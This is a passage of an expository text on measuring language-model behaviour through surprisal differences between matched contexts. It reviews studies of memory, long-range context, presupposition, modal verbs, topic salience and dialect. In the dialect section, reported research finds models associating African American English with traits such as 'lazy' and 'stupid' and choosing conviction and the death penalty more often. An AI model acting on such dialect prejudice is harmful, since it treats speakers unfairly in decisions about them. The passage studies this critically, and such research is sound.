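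A stronger test would use primes such as "A pilot drove a bus to a harbor". This has the same sequence of phrases as the prepositional-object form, but has no recipient and does not put a thing before a person. The control could be "A pilot drove to a harbor in a bus". If the first prime still made "The professor sent the tea to the band" more probable than the second did, the order of thing and recipient could not be the whole explanation. Lengthening the phrases in those primes would help separate the effect of phrase structure from the effect of the sequence of parts of speech.

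## Worked studies of memory, meaning and dialect

Many relations are harder to isolate than sentence structure. To test whether a model remembers a word, researchers have to compare a context that contains the word with one that doesn't, so repetition becomes the effect they measure instead of a confound. Changing a text's dialect alters its grammar and spelling throughout. Researchers have adapted the matched-context design to such relations, but each study leaves at least one rival explanation open.

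### Memory for a list of words

Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, tested how precisely models remember earlier words. They put lists of nouns into short stories. In one story, Mary writes down a list such as *county, muscle, vapor*, has a cup of coffee and reads the list again. The story then gives a second list, with either the same nouns in the same order, the same nouns in a new order, or new nouns.

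Their measure, repeat surprisal, is the mean surprisal of the nouns in the second list as a percentage of the mean in the first. It leaves out the first noun of each list. These are the medians for lists of ten unrelated nouns:

| Second list | GPT-2 | A similar model trained on much less text |
|---|---|---|
| Same nouns, same order | 2% | 88% |
| Same nouns, new order | 58% | 92% |
| New nouns | 96% | 99% |

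The new nouns show how much surprisal falls because a second list comes later in the story. In GPT-2, that fall is only 4 percentage points. The gap between 2% and 58% shows that the model's predictions also depend on the order of the nouns.

The 58% is not a simple score for remembering the nouns. A model that remembered all ten perfectly but knew nothing about their order would give each of the k nouns still to come a probability of 1/k. Over the nine nouns after the first, its mean surprisal would be

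log₂(9 × 8 × … × 1) / 9 = 2.05 bits.

If the nouns in the first list averaged 14 bits (an invented figure), repeat surprisal would be about 15%. GPT-2's figure is probably so much higher because the model predicts the nouns in their original order and so gives every other noun a low probability. Better memory for order can therefore raise surprisal on the reordered list.

The effect in GPT-2 hardly changed when Armeni and colleagues lengthened the text between the lists from 26 to 435 tokens. It also persisted when they scrambled the words that introduced the lists, so it did not depend on a well-formed statement that Mary read the same list again. An LSTM showed only a 5% drop at 26 tokens, and only if both lists came from one category, such as birds. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and newer models can retrieve exact text from much further back. In Liu's experiment with secret codes, 32,000 tokens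 of neutral text hardly reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's recall.

The design's weakest point is that it varies the target, since the new list has different words, which may be rarer or more common than the old ones. Armeni and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing all lists from the same pools and rotating each list so that every noun appeared in every position. A stricter version would keep the second list fixed and change the first. Subtracting the surprisal of *county, muscle, vapor* after the same list from its surprisal after a different list would cancel the effect of the nouns' frequency. It would also give the result in bits rather than as a percentage. Drops from 16 bits to 4 and from 8 to 2 are both 75%, although the first is twice as large in bits.

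### How much distant text contributes

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, studied ordinary Wikipedia text instead of lists. The test context was a stretch of 512 tokens in its original form, and the controls were altered versions of it, with the words shuffled or some of them deleted. The targets were the tokens that followed, and the text between the altered stretch and each target stayed intact. With S for the mean surprisal of the targets, the share of information that an alteration removes is

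[S(altered) − S(original)] / [S(absent) − S(original)].

If the targets average 4.00 bits of surprisal with the original text, 4.04 with the shuffled text and 4.10 with neither, shuffling removes 40% of the information that the original text provided.

A model trained on normal prose may do badly on a bare list of nouns because it has never seen such input, even if the nouns contain all the information it needs. To separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar input, O'Connor and Andreas trained a new model from scratch on each kind of altered text and tested it on the same kind. They call the resulting quantity usable information because it includes only what a given type of model can learn to extract. For example, a hash is a code computed from a password that almost completely determines the password, but it contains no usable information about the password because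 no practical model could work backwards from it.

| Alteration | Information lost, targets up to 256 tokens later | Information lost, targets 256 to 512 tokens later |
|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Groups of three words shuffled, each group intact | 31% | 50% |
| Words shuffled within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Sentences shuffled, each sentence intact | 17% | 14% |
| Only names and quantities kept | 39% | 31% |
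| Replaced with earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

The last row controls for topic. It replaces the original context with earlier text from the same document, which usually has the same topic. This removes more than half of the information, so most of the benefit comes from something more specific than the topic. Keeping only the nouns lost 20% of the information for the nearer targets, and keeping nouns and verbs lost 13%. For the farther targets, a context with only content words gave slightly better predictions than the original text. Deleting words cannot add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the deletion made the model less prone to memorize its training text.

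They also tested a model that had not trained on the altered texts. Deletions that had raised surprisal only a little after retraining now raised it considerably. Retraining measures how much a text can help models of a certain type predict, while testing a fixed model measures how that model responds to the altered text. A model retrained on nouns may learn to do without word order even if the original model relied on it. This is the main weakness of retraining as a way to study a particular model, because the model changes along with the context.

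The percentages are also shares of a small total. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity (2 to the power of the mean surprisal in bits) by about 4%, which is a drop in surprisal of 0.06 bits per token.

Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, used Llama-3.1-8B without retraining it for each alteration, which would have been very expensive. The target was a fixed 30-token stretch in the middle of each of 449 documents, in seven languages. Barenholtz placed up to 1,024 tokens of the preceding text before the target, once in the original order and once shuffled, and measured how much each extension of the context lowered perplexity.

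The shuffled control was necessary because perplexity fell steadily with longer contexts even when the text consisted of random tokens. A comparison with no context would therefore have shown long-range influence in noise. After Barenholtz subtracted the shuffled version, the influence of random text was close to zero. In real text, a token ten times as far away had roughly a tenth as much influence, or a fifteenth when measured with surprisal instead of perplexity.

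The model in this design did not train on shuffled text, a problem that O'Connor and Andreas avoided. The design also shuffles nearby and distant text together. When Barenholtz shuffled only a distant stretch and left the nearby text intact, the influence fell faster with distance. The main result therefore doesn't show how sensitive the model is to word order at a particular distance.

### Finding the tokens that depend on distant text

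An average over all tokens can hide strong dependence in a few of them. Recent studies find these tokens by comparing their log probabilities with and without distant text. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) counts a token as a key token if it meets two conditions:

S(token | nearby text) − S(token | full text) > 2

S(token | full text) < 2.

When surprisal is measured in nats, the first condition requires the full text to make the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second requires the token's probability with the full text to be above 13.5%, which excludes tokens that remain hard to predict. A surname whose probability rises from 1% to 60% gains 4.1 nats and meets both conditions. A word that rises from 0.01% to 0.1% gains 2.3 nats but fails the second condition because its surprisal is still 6.9 nats.

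Researchers use a reference model to select the key tokens, then test other models on them. Selecting tokens for their large gains in one model and then reporting that model's average gain on them would produce a large result by construction.

Other studies define the gain differently. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) compares a model that receives a long context with one that receives a short context. These can be different models, and the gain then also reflects how good each one is. The paper uses the absolute difference, so a token also scores highly if the long-context model assigns it a lower probability. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) uses the change in probability instead of log probability, which gives more weight to tokens that are likely given the longer context. With this measure, answer tokens scored clearly higher than other tokens on questions about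 a text.

None of these scores shows why a token depends on distant text. The control differs only in having less context, so the gain includes the effects of repetition, association and topic. A surname may be counted as depending on distant text just because it occurred there.

Comparing models on key tokens requires a further control, because a model may do better on them by making better use of nearby text. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) reports that a technique called CST lowered the surprisal of key tokens by 0.0239 nats in contexts of 32,000 tokens. With only the nearest 4,000 tokens available, CST lowered the surprisal of the same tokens by 0.0092 nats. The difference of 0.0147 nats, or 61% of the improvement, therefore depends on distant text. This crossed design compares two models instead of two targets. The same check on a collection of government reports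 was inconclusive.

### What "again" refers back to

The sentence "Megan again ate an apple" presupposes that Megan has eaten an apple before. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Dutch stories with such sentences to test whether models are sensitive to what a character did or only to the mention of an apple. People sometimes read an incoherent story more easily if it mentions an apple that Megan did not eat, an effect called a coherence illusion.

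Each of the 36 stories had four versions that ended with the same sentence. The table gives the surprisal of the Dutch words for "an apple" in two of the ten models, GEITje (7 billion parameters) and a version of GPT-Neo (125 million).

| What the story states earlier | GEITje (bits) | GPT-Neo (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Megan ate a yellow apple but not a green apple | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Megan ate a yellow apple but not a green pear | 4.7 | 7.1 |
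| Megan ate a yellow pear but not a green apple | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Megan ate a yellow pear but not a green pear | 17.4 | 13.3 |

Takmaz and colleagues focus on the last two rows. Both stories are incoherent, but mentioning the uneaten apple lowers surprisal by 8.9 bits in GEITje and 5.2 bits in GPT-Neo. Surprisal fell in all ten models, which the researchers take as evidence that models have coherence illusions too. For both models in the table, surprisal also helped predict how long people looked at this part of the sentence.

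This comparison does not control for repetition. *Apple* occurs in only one of the two contexts, so contextual entrainment could produce the effect, as Takmaz and colleagues recognize. The control with two pears also exaggerates the effect, because two mentions of a pear followed by *again* make *pear* very likely and leave little probability for *apple*.

The two middle rows are a better test of whether the model uses what Megan ate. Both contexts mention one apple and one pear, and the apple is closer to the target in the incoherent story. Repetition alone should therefore make surprisal lower in the incoherent story, but it is lower in the coherent one, by 3.9 bits in GEITje and 0.9 bits in GPT-Neo. In a second set of stories, a manager eats one fruit and an assistant eats the other, and the order of the two varies. The difference is then 3.6 bits in GEITje and 0.1 bits in GPT-Neo. The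 output of GEITje, the larger model, clearly depends on who ate what, but there is almost no sign of this in GPT-Neo.

Even the larger difference may have little to do with the word *again*, since a model might assign a higher probability to someone eating an apple if that person has already eaten one. Running the same stories without *again* would show how much the word contributes to the difference.

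Takmaz and colleagues also switched off the 25 attention heads in a Dutch version of GPT-2 whose behavior differed most between the last two contexts. In the first set of stories, this changed surprisal after the three contexts that mention an apple but not after the one that doesn't. The researchers suggest that these heads track what *again* refers to, but heads that copy earlier words would produce the same result.

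### Two senses of "may" and "must"

"Alex must be at school" can express an obligation or an inference. Başar and colleagues measured the surprisal of *must* and *may* in 40 sentences for each combination of verb and sense. Human participants had checked the sentences for the intended sense. In one obligation context, Snow White lives in a castle, and the text continues "the princess declares that the dwarfs must too". In the matching inference context, sunlight turns trolls to stone, and the text continues "the wizard figures that the dwarfs must too".

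In the three larger models (Pythia 6.9B, GPT-2 and RoBERTa), *must* was less surprising in contexts that suggested obligation, and *may* was less surprising in those that suggested inference. This matches usage in mostly written American English, where 84% of uses of *must* express obligation or a related meaning and 83% of uses of *may* express possibility or belief. Four models with fewer than 15 million parameters showed no clear preference.

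The two contexts in each pair differ in almost everything before the target, including the topic and the verb that introduces the clause. Başar and colleagues tested which part mattered by removing parts of the context. Removing the opening sentence about Snow White or the trolls changed the surprisals little, but removing the introductory clause, such as "the princess declares that", made the surprisals for the two senses much more similar.

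A second measure gave a similar result. For each sense, they averaged the model's activations for the verb over some of the sentences, then assigned each remaining sentence to the sense with the closer average. The table gives the accuracy for *must*.

| Text before the verb's clause | GPT-2 | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence and introductory clause | 97% | 93% |
| Introductory clause only | 90% | 89% |
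| Opening sentence only | 78% | 80% |

Başar and colleagues suggest that the introductory clause helps by attributing the judgment to another person, but both introductory clauses do this and differ only in the verb and the character. A simpler explanation for the surprisals is that *must* is more common after *declares* than after *figures*. Using "the princess says that" in both contexts would remove this confound, so that only the situation could determine the sense of *must*.

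A deeper problem is that surprisal measures how expected the word is, whichever sense it has:

P(must | context) = P(must as obligation | context) + P(must as inference | context).

A model could assign *must* a higher probability after an obligation context without distinguishing its obligation sense from its inference sense. A test of that distinction has to measure surprisal on text after the verb. For example, "or the queen will be angry" suits an obligation, and "because their boots are by the door" suits an inference. Measuring both continuations after both contexts would give a crossed design.

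### The main topic of a document

In *Expect the Unexpected?*, Lin and Zeldes (2026) tested whether mentioning a document's central person or thing makes the rest of the document more predictable. They used 255 English documents from 16 genres, each with five summaries. The salience score of a person or thing is the number of summaries that mention it, from 0 to 5.

The context was the name of one such person or thing, followed by a colon, and the targets were all the sentences in the document. In an article about discrimination, for instance, Lin and Zeldes compared the surprisal of the same sentences after "Discrimination:", which all five summaries mention, and after "Psychologists:", which none do. Because every name comes before the same sentences, where it originally appeared in the document cannot affect the result. Longer names provide more information and may contain other names,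 so they repeated the experiment with only the main noun of each name.

They report mean surprisal per token in standard deviations from the average for the document:

| Context | Salience score 0 | Salience score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | +0.02 | −0.35 |
| Main noun only | +0.04 | −0.47 |

The effect was larger with the stricter control, so the length of the names does not explain it. Its size in bits is unclear, however, because the standard deviation describes how much the effects of different names vary within a document. If those effects are all similar, half a standard deviation could be a very small fraction of a bit.

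The main rival explanation is repetition. A document usually mentions its central topic often, so many of the target sentences contain the prompt word. One sentence in the article is about "the prevalence of discrimination across racial groups". Contextual entrainment would lower the surprisal of *discrimination* there even if the model did not use the topic. Leaving out the repeated words when averaging surprisal would remove this direct effect.

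The differences between genres have more than one possible explanation. The effect was strong in academic articles, biographies and fiction, but not significant in conversations or video blogs. Lin and Zeldes attribute the difference to frequent changes of topic in speech. Another reason could be that speakers refer to a topic as *it* or *that* more often than writers do, which would leave fewer repeated words.

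### Prejudice against a dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether models associate African American English with negative traits. They adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The test contexts were 2,019 tweets in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The controls were translations into Standard American English, which for this tweet begins "I am so happy". They put each text into prompts such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured the probability of trait words such as *intelligent* and *lazy*.

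Each trait word is the same in both contexts, so its frequency cancels. Ranking many trait words by how much the context changes their surprisal also removes any effect the dialect has on adjectives in general. Hofmann and colleagues found that the five words most strongly associated with African American English in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 included *ignorant*, *lazy* and *stupid*. All three were also among the five traits that Americans most often attributed to African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951.

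Prompts that named African Americans gave very different results from texts in African American English. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the top five words for GPT-4. They were *passionate*, *intelligent*, *ambitious*, *artistic* and *brilliant* when the prompts named the group, and *suspicious*, *aggressive*, *loud*, *rude* and *ignorant* after texts in the dialect.

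Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of training on human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5. The table shows how favorable the most strongly associated words were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Contains African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant. Unless another difference between the two models explains the results, the training improved the model's associations with the group's name but barely changed its associations with the dialect. A researcher who had only asked about African Americans directly would have missed the prejudice. Larger models also showed less prejudice when the prompt named the group but more in response to the dialect.

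The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. When the only evidence in a defendant's case was one of these texts, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. For defendants convicted of first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively.

In a test with 84 occupations, the average association with African American English was slightly negative, at −0.046. Unusual spelling could make any occupation less probable as the next word, so this average is weaker evidence of prejudice than the differences between occupations. Occupations more strongly associated with the dialect tended to have lower prestige, which a general effect of spelling could not explain. The association accounted for 19% of the variance in prestige.

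Informality is the hardest confound to exclude, since the translations differ from the tweets in spelling and style as well as dialect. Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with added noise, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or nonstandard text could not explain the results. They also found negative associations with each of eight features, including *ain't* and the use of *be* for habitual actions. A closer control would be Standard American English with the casual spelling of the original tweets, such as *cus* and *feelin*.

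The effect also doesn't show whether the models infer that the speaker is Black and then apply a stereotype, or directly associate features of the dialect with negative traits. Either process would have the same consequences for speakers.

The newest model in the study was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the size of the effect in current models is an open question. Hofmann and colleagues had to modify the method in some GPT-4 experiments because OpenAI's interface often did not provide probabilities for all the trait words.

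## What a surprisal difference does and does not show about the model

Suppose a model assigns lower surprisal to "The piano is right of Ali" after "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left" than after the same text with *right* in place of *left*. A researcher could make any of four claims from this result, each stronger than the one before.

| Claim | In the piano example | Evidence needed |
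|---|---|---|
| The output depends on which context came first | Changing *left* to *right* changes the target's probability | The surprisal difference |
| The output depends on the relation and not on a correlated feature | The change comes from where the piano ends up | Controls for each rival explanation |
| An internal state represents the relation | Some activations encode that the piano is on Ali's right | Measurements inside the model |
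| The model uses that state in ordinary text | The same activations affect predictions in stories and news | Changes to the state, and tests on natural text |

Dependence on the context is certain for the items tested, even if there is only one, because nothing but the earlier text changes.

It is less certain that the model depends on the relation. Controls rule out rival explanations one at a time, so an explanation the researcher hasn't thought of could still account for the surprisal difference.

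### Rules that agree on some items and disagree on others

Three very simple hypothetical models each use a rule to pick a direction from the context. The target is always "The piano is right of Ali", and each model's surprisal at *right* is 2 bits lower when its rule picks *right* than when it picks *left*. The copying rule picks the direction word in the context. The tracking rule works out which side of Ali the piano is on at the end of the context. The reversing rule copies the direction word but swaps it for its opposite after *turns*.

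| Test context | Control context | Copying (bits) | Tracking (bits) | Reversing (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To the right of Ali is a piano." | "To the left of Ali is a piano." | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left." | "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right." | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| "The piano is behind Ali. Ali turns right." | "The piano is behind Ali. Ali turns left." | +2 | +2 | −2 |

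If every item resembled the top row, copying and tracking would give identical results, however many items there were. The two rules have opposite effects when the piano starts in front of Ali. But a researcher who used only those items could not distinguish the reversing rule from tracking, so the items with the piano behind Ali are also needed.

Other rules would fit all three rows. For example, a list of the right answer for every starting position and turn would succeed on any item with one turn but fail when Ali turns twice. New kinds of items can eliminate more of these rules, but no finite set of items can eliminate all of them.

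A real model may combine copying and tracking. If copying contributes *c* bits, tracking contributes *t* bits, and their effects add, the context effect is *t* + *c* in the top row and *t* − *c* in the middle row. Measured effects of 3 bits and 1 bit would then give *t* = 2 and *c* = 1. This calculation assumes that tracking contributes equally in both rows, which is doubtful because only the middle row requires the model to work out the result of a turn.

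### Reasoning backwards from surprisal

The size of a surprisal difference does not identify its cause. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 50 ordinary sentences and four variants of each. For "John was craving a glass of cold water", the variants ended in "cold beer", "water cold", "cold tears" and "cold laptops". The ungrammatical "water cold" did not stand out, as it should have if surprisal were a specific sign of bad grammar.

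Variants like "cold laptops" raised surprisal significantly more than the ungrammatical variants in all eight models. Variants like "cold tears" raised it about as much as the ungrammatical ones in seven models and more in the eighth. Leivada and colleagues conclude that probability differences alone cannot establish what a model has learned about syntax. They compare the inference to seeing a diner's disgust and concluding that the dish has too much salt, when the cause could be too much oregano.

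This is a good argument against inferring the cause from surprisal alone, but a weaker one against matched comparisons, in which the researcher already knows what differs. "Water cold" has the same words as "cold water" and nearly the same message, so the rise in surprisal must come from the order. "Cold laptops" changes the message, and according to Hu and colleagues, an improbable message can raise surprisal more than a grammatical error does. Likewise, only the controls can separate an effect of the relation from an effect of word association.

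### From the output to an internal state

Even with perfect controls, surprisal differences would not show how the model computed its probabilities. A table that listed a probability for every tested item could produce the same surprisals as a model that tracked the piano.

In a real model, the context can affect the target only through the activations, so if the target's surprisal differs between the two contexts, the activations must differ too. But they would differ even if they encoded only the words. To represent the relation, the model must have a state that is common to the contexts in which the piano ends up on Ali's right, however the text describes this, and absent when it ends up on the left.

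Models with similar outputs can also differ considerably inside. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, gave unfinished sentences to small versions of GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, and measured the probabilities of endings that people had suggested. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92. The researchers then applied the logit lens, which turns an earlier layer's activations into next-token predictions by treating them as if they came from the last layer.

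They counted how many of the top ten predictions at each layer were English words. In Pythia, the share began very low, rose steeply and leveled off around layer 10 of 13. In GPT-2, it was fairly high throughout, apart from a drop just before the last layer. In RoBERTa, it began high, fell in the middle layers and recovered. After a passage about Easter Island's ecosystem "suffering from the effects of", Pythia's early predictions were mostly strings of brackets, while GPT-2's included *the* and *a*.

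The logit lens may exaggerate this contrast. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix to convert tokens to activations and back, while Pythia uses a separate matrix for each step. Pythia's early activations may therefore contain information about words in a form that the lens cannot decode, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues attribute Pythia's pattern to the separate matrices. Still, the final probabilities would not have revealed even this difference in design.

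Researchers can look for a shared state directly. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* averages a model's activations over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, then subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction along which new sentences can be sorted. Across 25 models, this direction also worked for many kinds of error not used to compute it, and properties such as plausibility could not fully explain the result. This is much better evidence of an internal distinction than a difference in probability is.

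Showing that a model uses information in its activations requires a causal intervention, which changes the activations themselves. Recovering the information with a probe is not enough. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) trained three kinds of probes to recover sentence structure from the activations of 32 models. Probe accuracy did not predict how often the models gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair.

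### The dispute over surprisal as a theory

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues direct their criticism mainly at surprisal theory, which holds that the effort of processing a word increases in proportion to its surprisal. The theory's supporters see it as an account of what readers compute, not how they compute it. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes the theory as neutral about representations and algorithms.

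Buxó-Lugo and colleagues reply that a researcher who uses surprisal from a particular language model also commits to that model's representations and algorithm. Many studies compare dozens of models and keep the one that best fits reading times, without explaining why people should process language the way that model does. They also mention the Natural Stories Corpus, a widely used collection of reading times whose original release was misaligned by one word. Researchers had reported good fits to the misaligned data, perhaps because slow reading often carries over to the next word, and no one had detected the error from those fits.

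Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, makes a more general objection: for practically any pattern of difficulty, some language model has surprisals that match it. If d(w | c) is the difficulty of word w after context c, define

q(w | c) = e^(−d(w | c)) / Z_c,

where Z_c makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three possible next words and invented difficulties, the calculation is:

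| Difficulty | e^(−difficulty) | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 2.41 |

Each surprisal is the difficulty minus 0.59, so the theory fits perfectly, and it would fit any other three numbers just as well. The theory makes a testable prediction only if something other than the reading data determines which language model to use.

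According to Cotterell, researchers long assumed that the right model was the one that best predicted text. That assumption was testable, and studies since 2023 have found that, beyond a certain size, models that are better at predicting text are worse at predicting reading times. Cotterell would instead derive the model from independent facts about readers, such as the limits of their memory.

The two critiques partly disagree. Cotterell thinks the argument by Buxó-Lugo and colleagues would apply equally to any abstract theory, since measuring one requires some concrete mechanism. Cotterell also finds that they give no criterion for calling a transformer a black box but not a grammar-based model.

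Neither critique rules out using surprisal to study a language model. The tautology arises because the reader's probabilities are unknown and researchers can choose a model to stand in for them. When the model itself is the subject, its probabilities are known, so researchers don't have to choose a stand-in. But many mechanisms can produce the same probabilities in a language model too, so a context effect cannot identify the mechanism.

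### From test items to ordinary text

Strictly matched contexts remove the cues that usually accompany a relation. In ordinary text about an orchestra, the person who picks up a violin is usually the musician, and the word *orchestra* already makes *violin* more likely. A model could therefore make most such predictions from association and use the relation only when a researcher has removed the other cues. In the invented example with Maria and Paul, the whole context contributed 11.7 bits, of which 1.2 came from specifying which of them plays in the orchestra. The 1.2 bits show that the relation can affect the output, but a model might rarely depend on it in ordinary text.

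Another difficulty is that templates can produce sentences unlike anything people write. GPT-2 Large, for example, showed much weaker structural priming after nonsensical primes. In a test of grammar, the effect of an improbable meaning cancels out if both sentences in the pair share it, but the size of the surprisal difference may still not be typical of ordinary sentences.

Researchers can partly check whether templates created the effect by taking passages from real documents and editing only the words that establish the relation. If the effect has the same sign and a similar size in these passages, the templates probably did not create it. If it disappears, the evidence supports the claim only for the templates. Even a matching result shows only that the output depends on the relation in natural passages, not that it does so through a particular internal state.

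### When the context effect is close to zero

A result close to zero can also have several causes. One is that **the target was already almost certain**. If its probability after the control context is 0.98, its surprisal is −log₂ 0.98, or 0.03 bits, and no test context can lower it by more than that. If the test context raises the probability to 0.999, the context effect is only 0.028 bits, even though the combined probability of all other continuations has fallen by a factor of 20, from 0.02 to 0.001.

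The surprisal of those alternatives, taken together, rises by 4.3 bits. Measuring that surprisal, or the log odds of the target, would show the change. Choosing targets that are moderately surprising after the control context is better still.

**Opposite effects can cancel.** If 20 items have an effect of +1.5 bits and 20 have −1.5 bits, the mean is zero even though the context matters in every item. The standard deviation, about 1.5 bits, distinguishes this from 40 effects that are all close to zero. To find out what separates the two groups, the researcher should divide the items by a property chosen in advance, such as the target's structure, rather than by the sign of the effect, which would always produce two groups.

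Effects can also cancel within an item. In the piano example, a model in which copying and tracking each contribute 2 bits shows no effect when the piano starts in front of Ali, because *t* − *c* is zero. A researcher who saw only those items might conclude that the model doesn't track the piano. The items in the top row would show an effect of 4 bits, more than either process could produce alone.

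A mean difference near zero may only show that the test is too imprecise to detect an effect. A mean of 0.05 bits with a confidence interval from −1.4 to 1.5 is compatible with a large effect in either direction. With an interval from −0.05 to 0.15, the researcher can rule out an average effect above 0.15 bits with reasonable confidence. To judge whether an effect of that size is negligible, the researcher needs a reference, such as the effect of stating outright that the piano is on Ali's right. If the outright statement has no effect either, the problem lies in the target or the measure.

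### Information that does not reach the output

A model's activations can contain information that its output probabilities do not reflect. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this for facts learned in training. They pair every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one, and define the model's knowledge of the answer as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the output probabilities (external knowledge) or from the activations (internal knowledge). If the internal score ranks answers better than every external score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

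The study tested chat versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to judge which were correct, and added the true answer if it was missing. The external scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would answer "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on about 2,000 other questions.

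One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The question had two correct and four incorrect answers, which made eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to rank.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability in Gemma 2 | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
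| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |

The probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight. Across all questions, the probe scored higher than every external measure for each model and each type of fact. On average, it scored 40% higher than the best external measure (57% higher in Gemma and 14% in Llama).

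For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in those samples.

As with any probe, the model itself may never use the information the probe finds. This limitation is more serious than the possibility that the probe learned a shortcut from its labeled examples. An obvious shortcut would be to favor answers the model is likely to give, because the correct answers in the probe's training set were the model's own most likely answers. But that shortcut would have lowered the rank of answers the model never gave.

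This experiment tested facts learned in training, but the same gap could arise for a relation stated in the context. A null context effect therefore shows only that the relation had no detectable influence on the target's probability, and the activations may still contain information about it.

### Output probabilities and direct questions

Of the external scores, asking the model whether an answer was correct always worked best, so the result depends on how a researcher measures the output. The debate over which output measure to trust began with the opposite finding, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023). That paper compared the probabilities models assign to words and sentences with their answers to questions about them. For example, a researcher can compare the probabilities of *is* and *are* after "The keys to the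 cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is likely to come next.

Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models had to predict a sentence's last word, choose the more plausible ending ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judge whether a sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences. Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results, and these measurements agreed less with the models' answers to prompts as the task and the prompt's wording moved further from next-word prediction.

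To answer a question correctly, a model must interpret the question and report a judgment, as well as have the knowledge being tested. Hu and Levy therefore argue that a wrong answer is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a linguistic generalization. They suggest treating the model's probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance. Linguists use these terms for what speakers know and what they do on a particular occasion.

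Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For models below 70 billion, comparing probabilities gave more correct results than asking the model, but asking was more accurate from 70 billion upwards. Both methods were accurate overall but agreed only weakly on individual items, with a kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

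Song and colleagues also tested whether the answers were reports of the model's own probabilities. If so, a model's answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They found no evidence that the answers do. Answers and probabilities seem to draw on partly different knowledge.

Questions also worked better for the larger Gemma 4 models in Pasternak's test of emphasis. When the 31-billion-parameter model was shown both sentences in a pair, it chose the right one in up to 95.3% of pairs. Asking for a yes or no about one sentence at a time worked much less well. Pasternak suggests that probabilities test something like production and answers test something like comprehension, so neither is the single correct measure of what a model has learned.

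Hu and Levy's warning about negative results therefore applies to both direct questions and surprisal measurements. A small model may show a clear context effect in surprisal but fail to answer where the piano is because it can't handle the question. A large chat model may answer correctly while the surprisal of "The piano is right of Ali" barely changes between contexts, perhaps because it would never phrase the answer that way. If it keeps answering correctly on items that rule out copying and reversing, its output depends on where the piano ends up, despite the small surprisal difference.

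## Checking the inference by changing the model's internal states

Researchers most often use activation patching to test whether a model represents a relation internally and uses that representation. In this causal intervention, they copy an activation from a run on one context into a run on another, as Ding did with the activations for *the deer*.

### Moving a context effect between runs

Take the invented example in which the test context is "Maria plays in an orchestra and Paul works in a bakery" and the control swaps the two names. The target, "Maria picked up her violin", has a surprisal of 20.5 bits after the control and 19.3 bits after the test context, so the context effect is 1.2 bits. To follow this effect inside the model, a researcher would:

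1. Run the model on the test context and target, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the control context and target, but replace one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position, for example the activation for *orchestra* after layer 10.
3. Measure the target's surprisal in this patched run.
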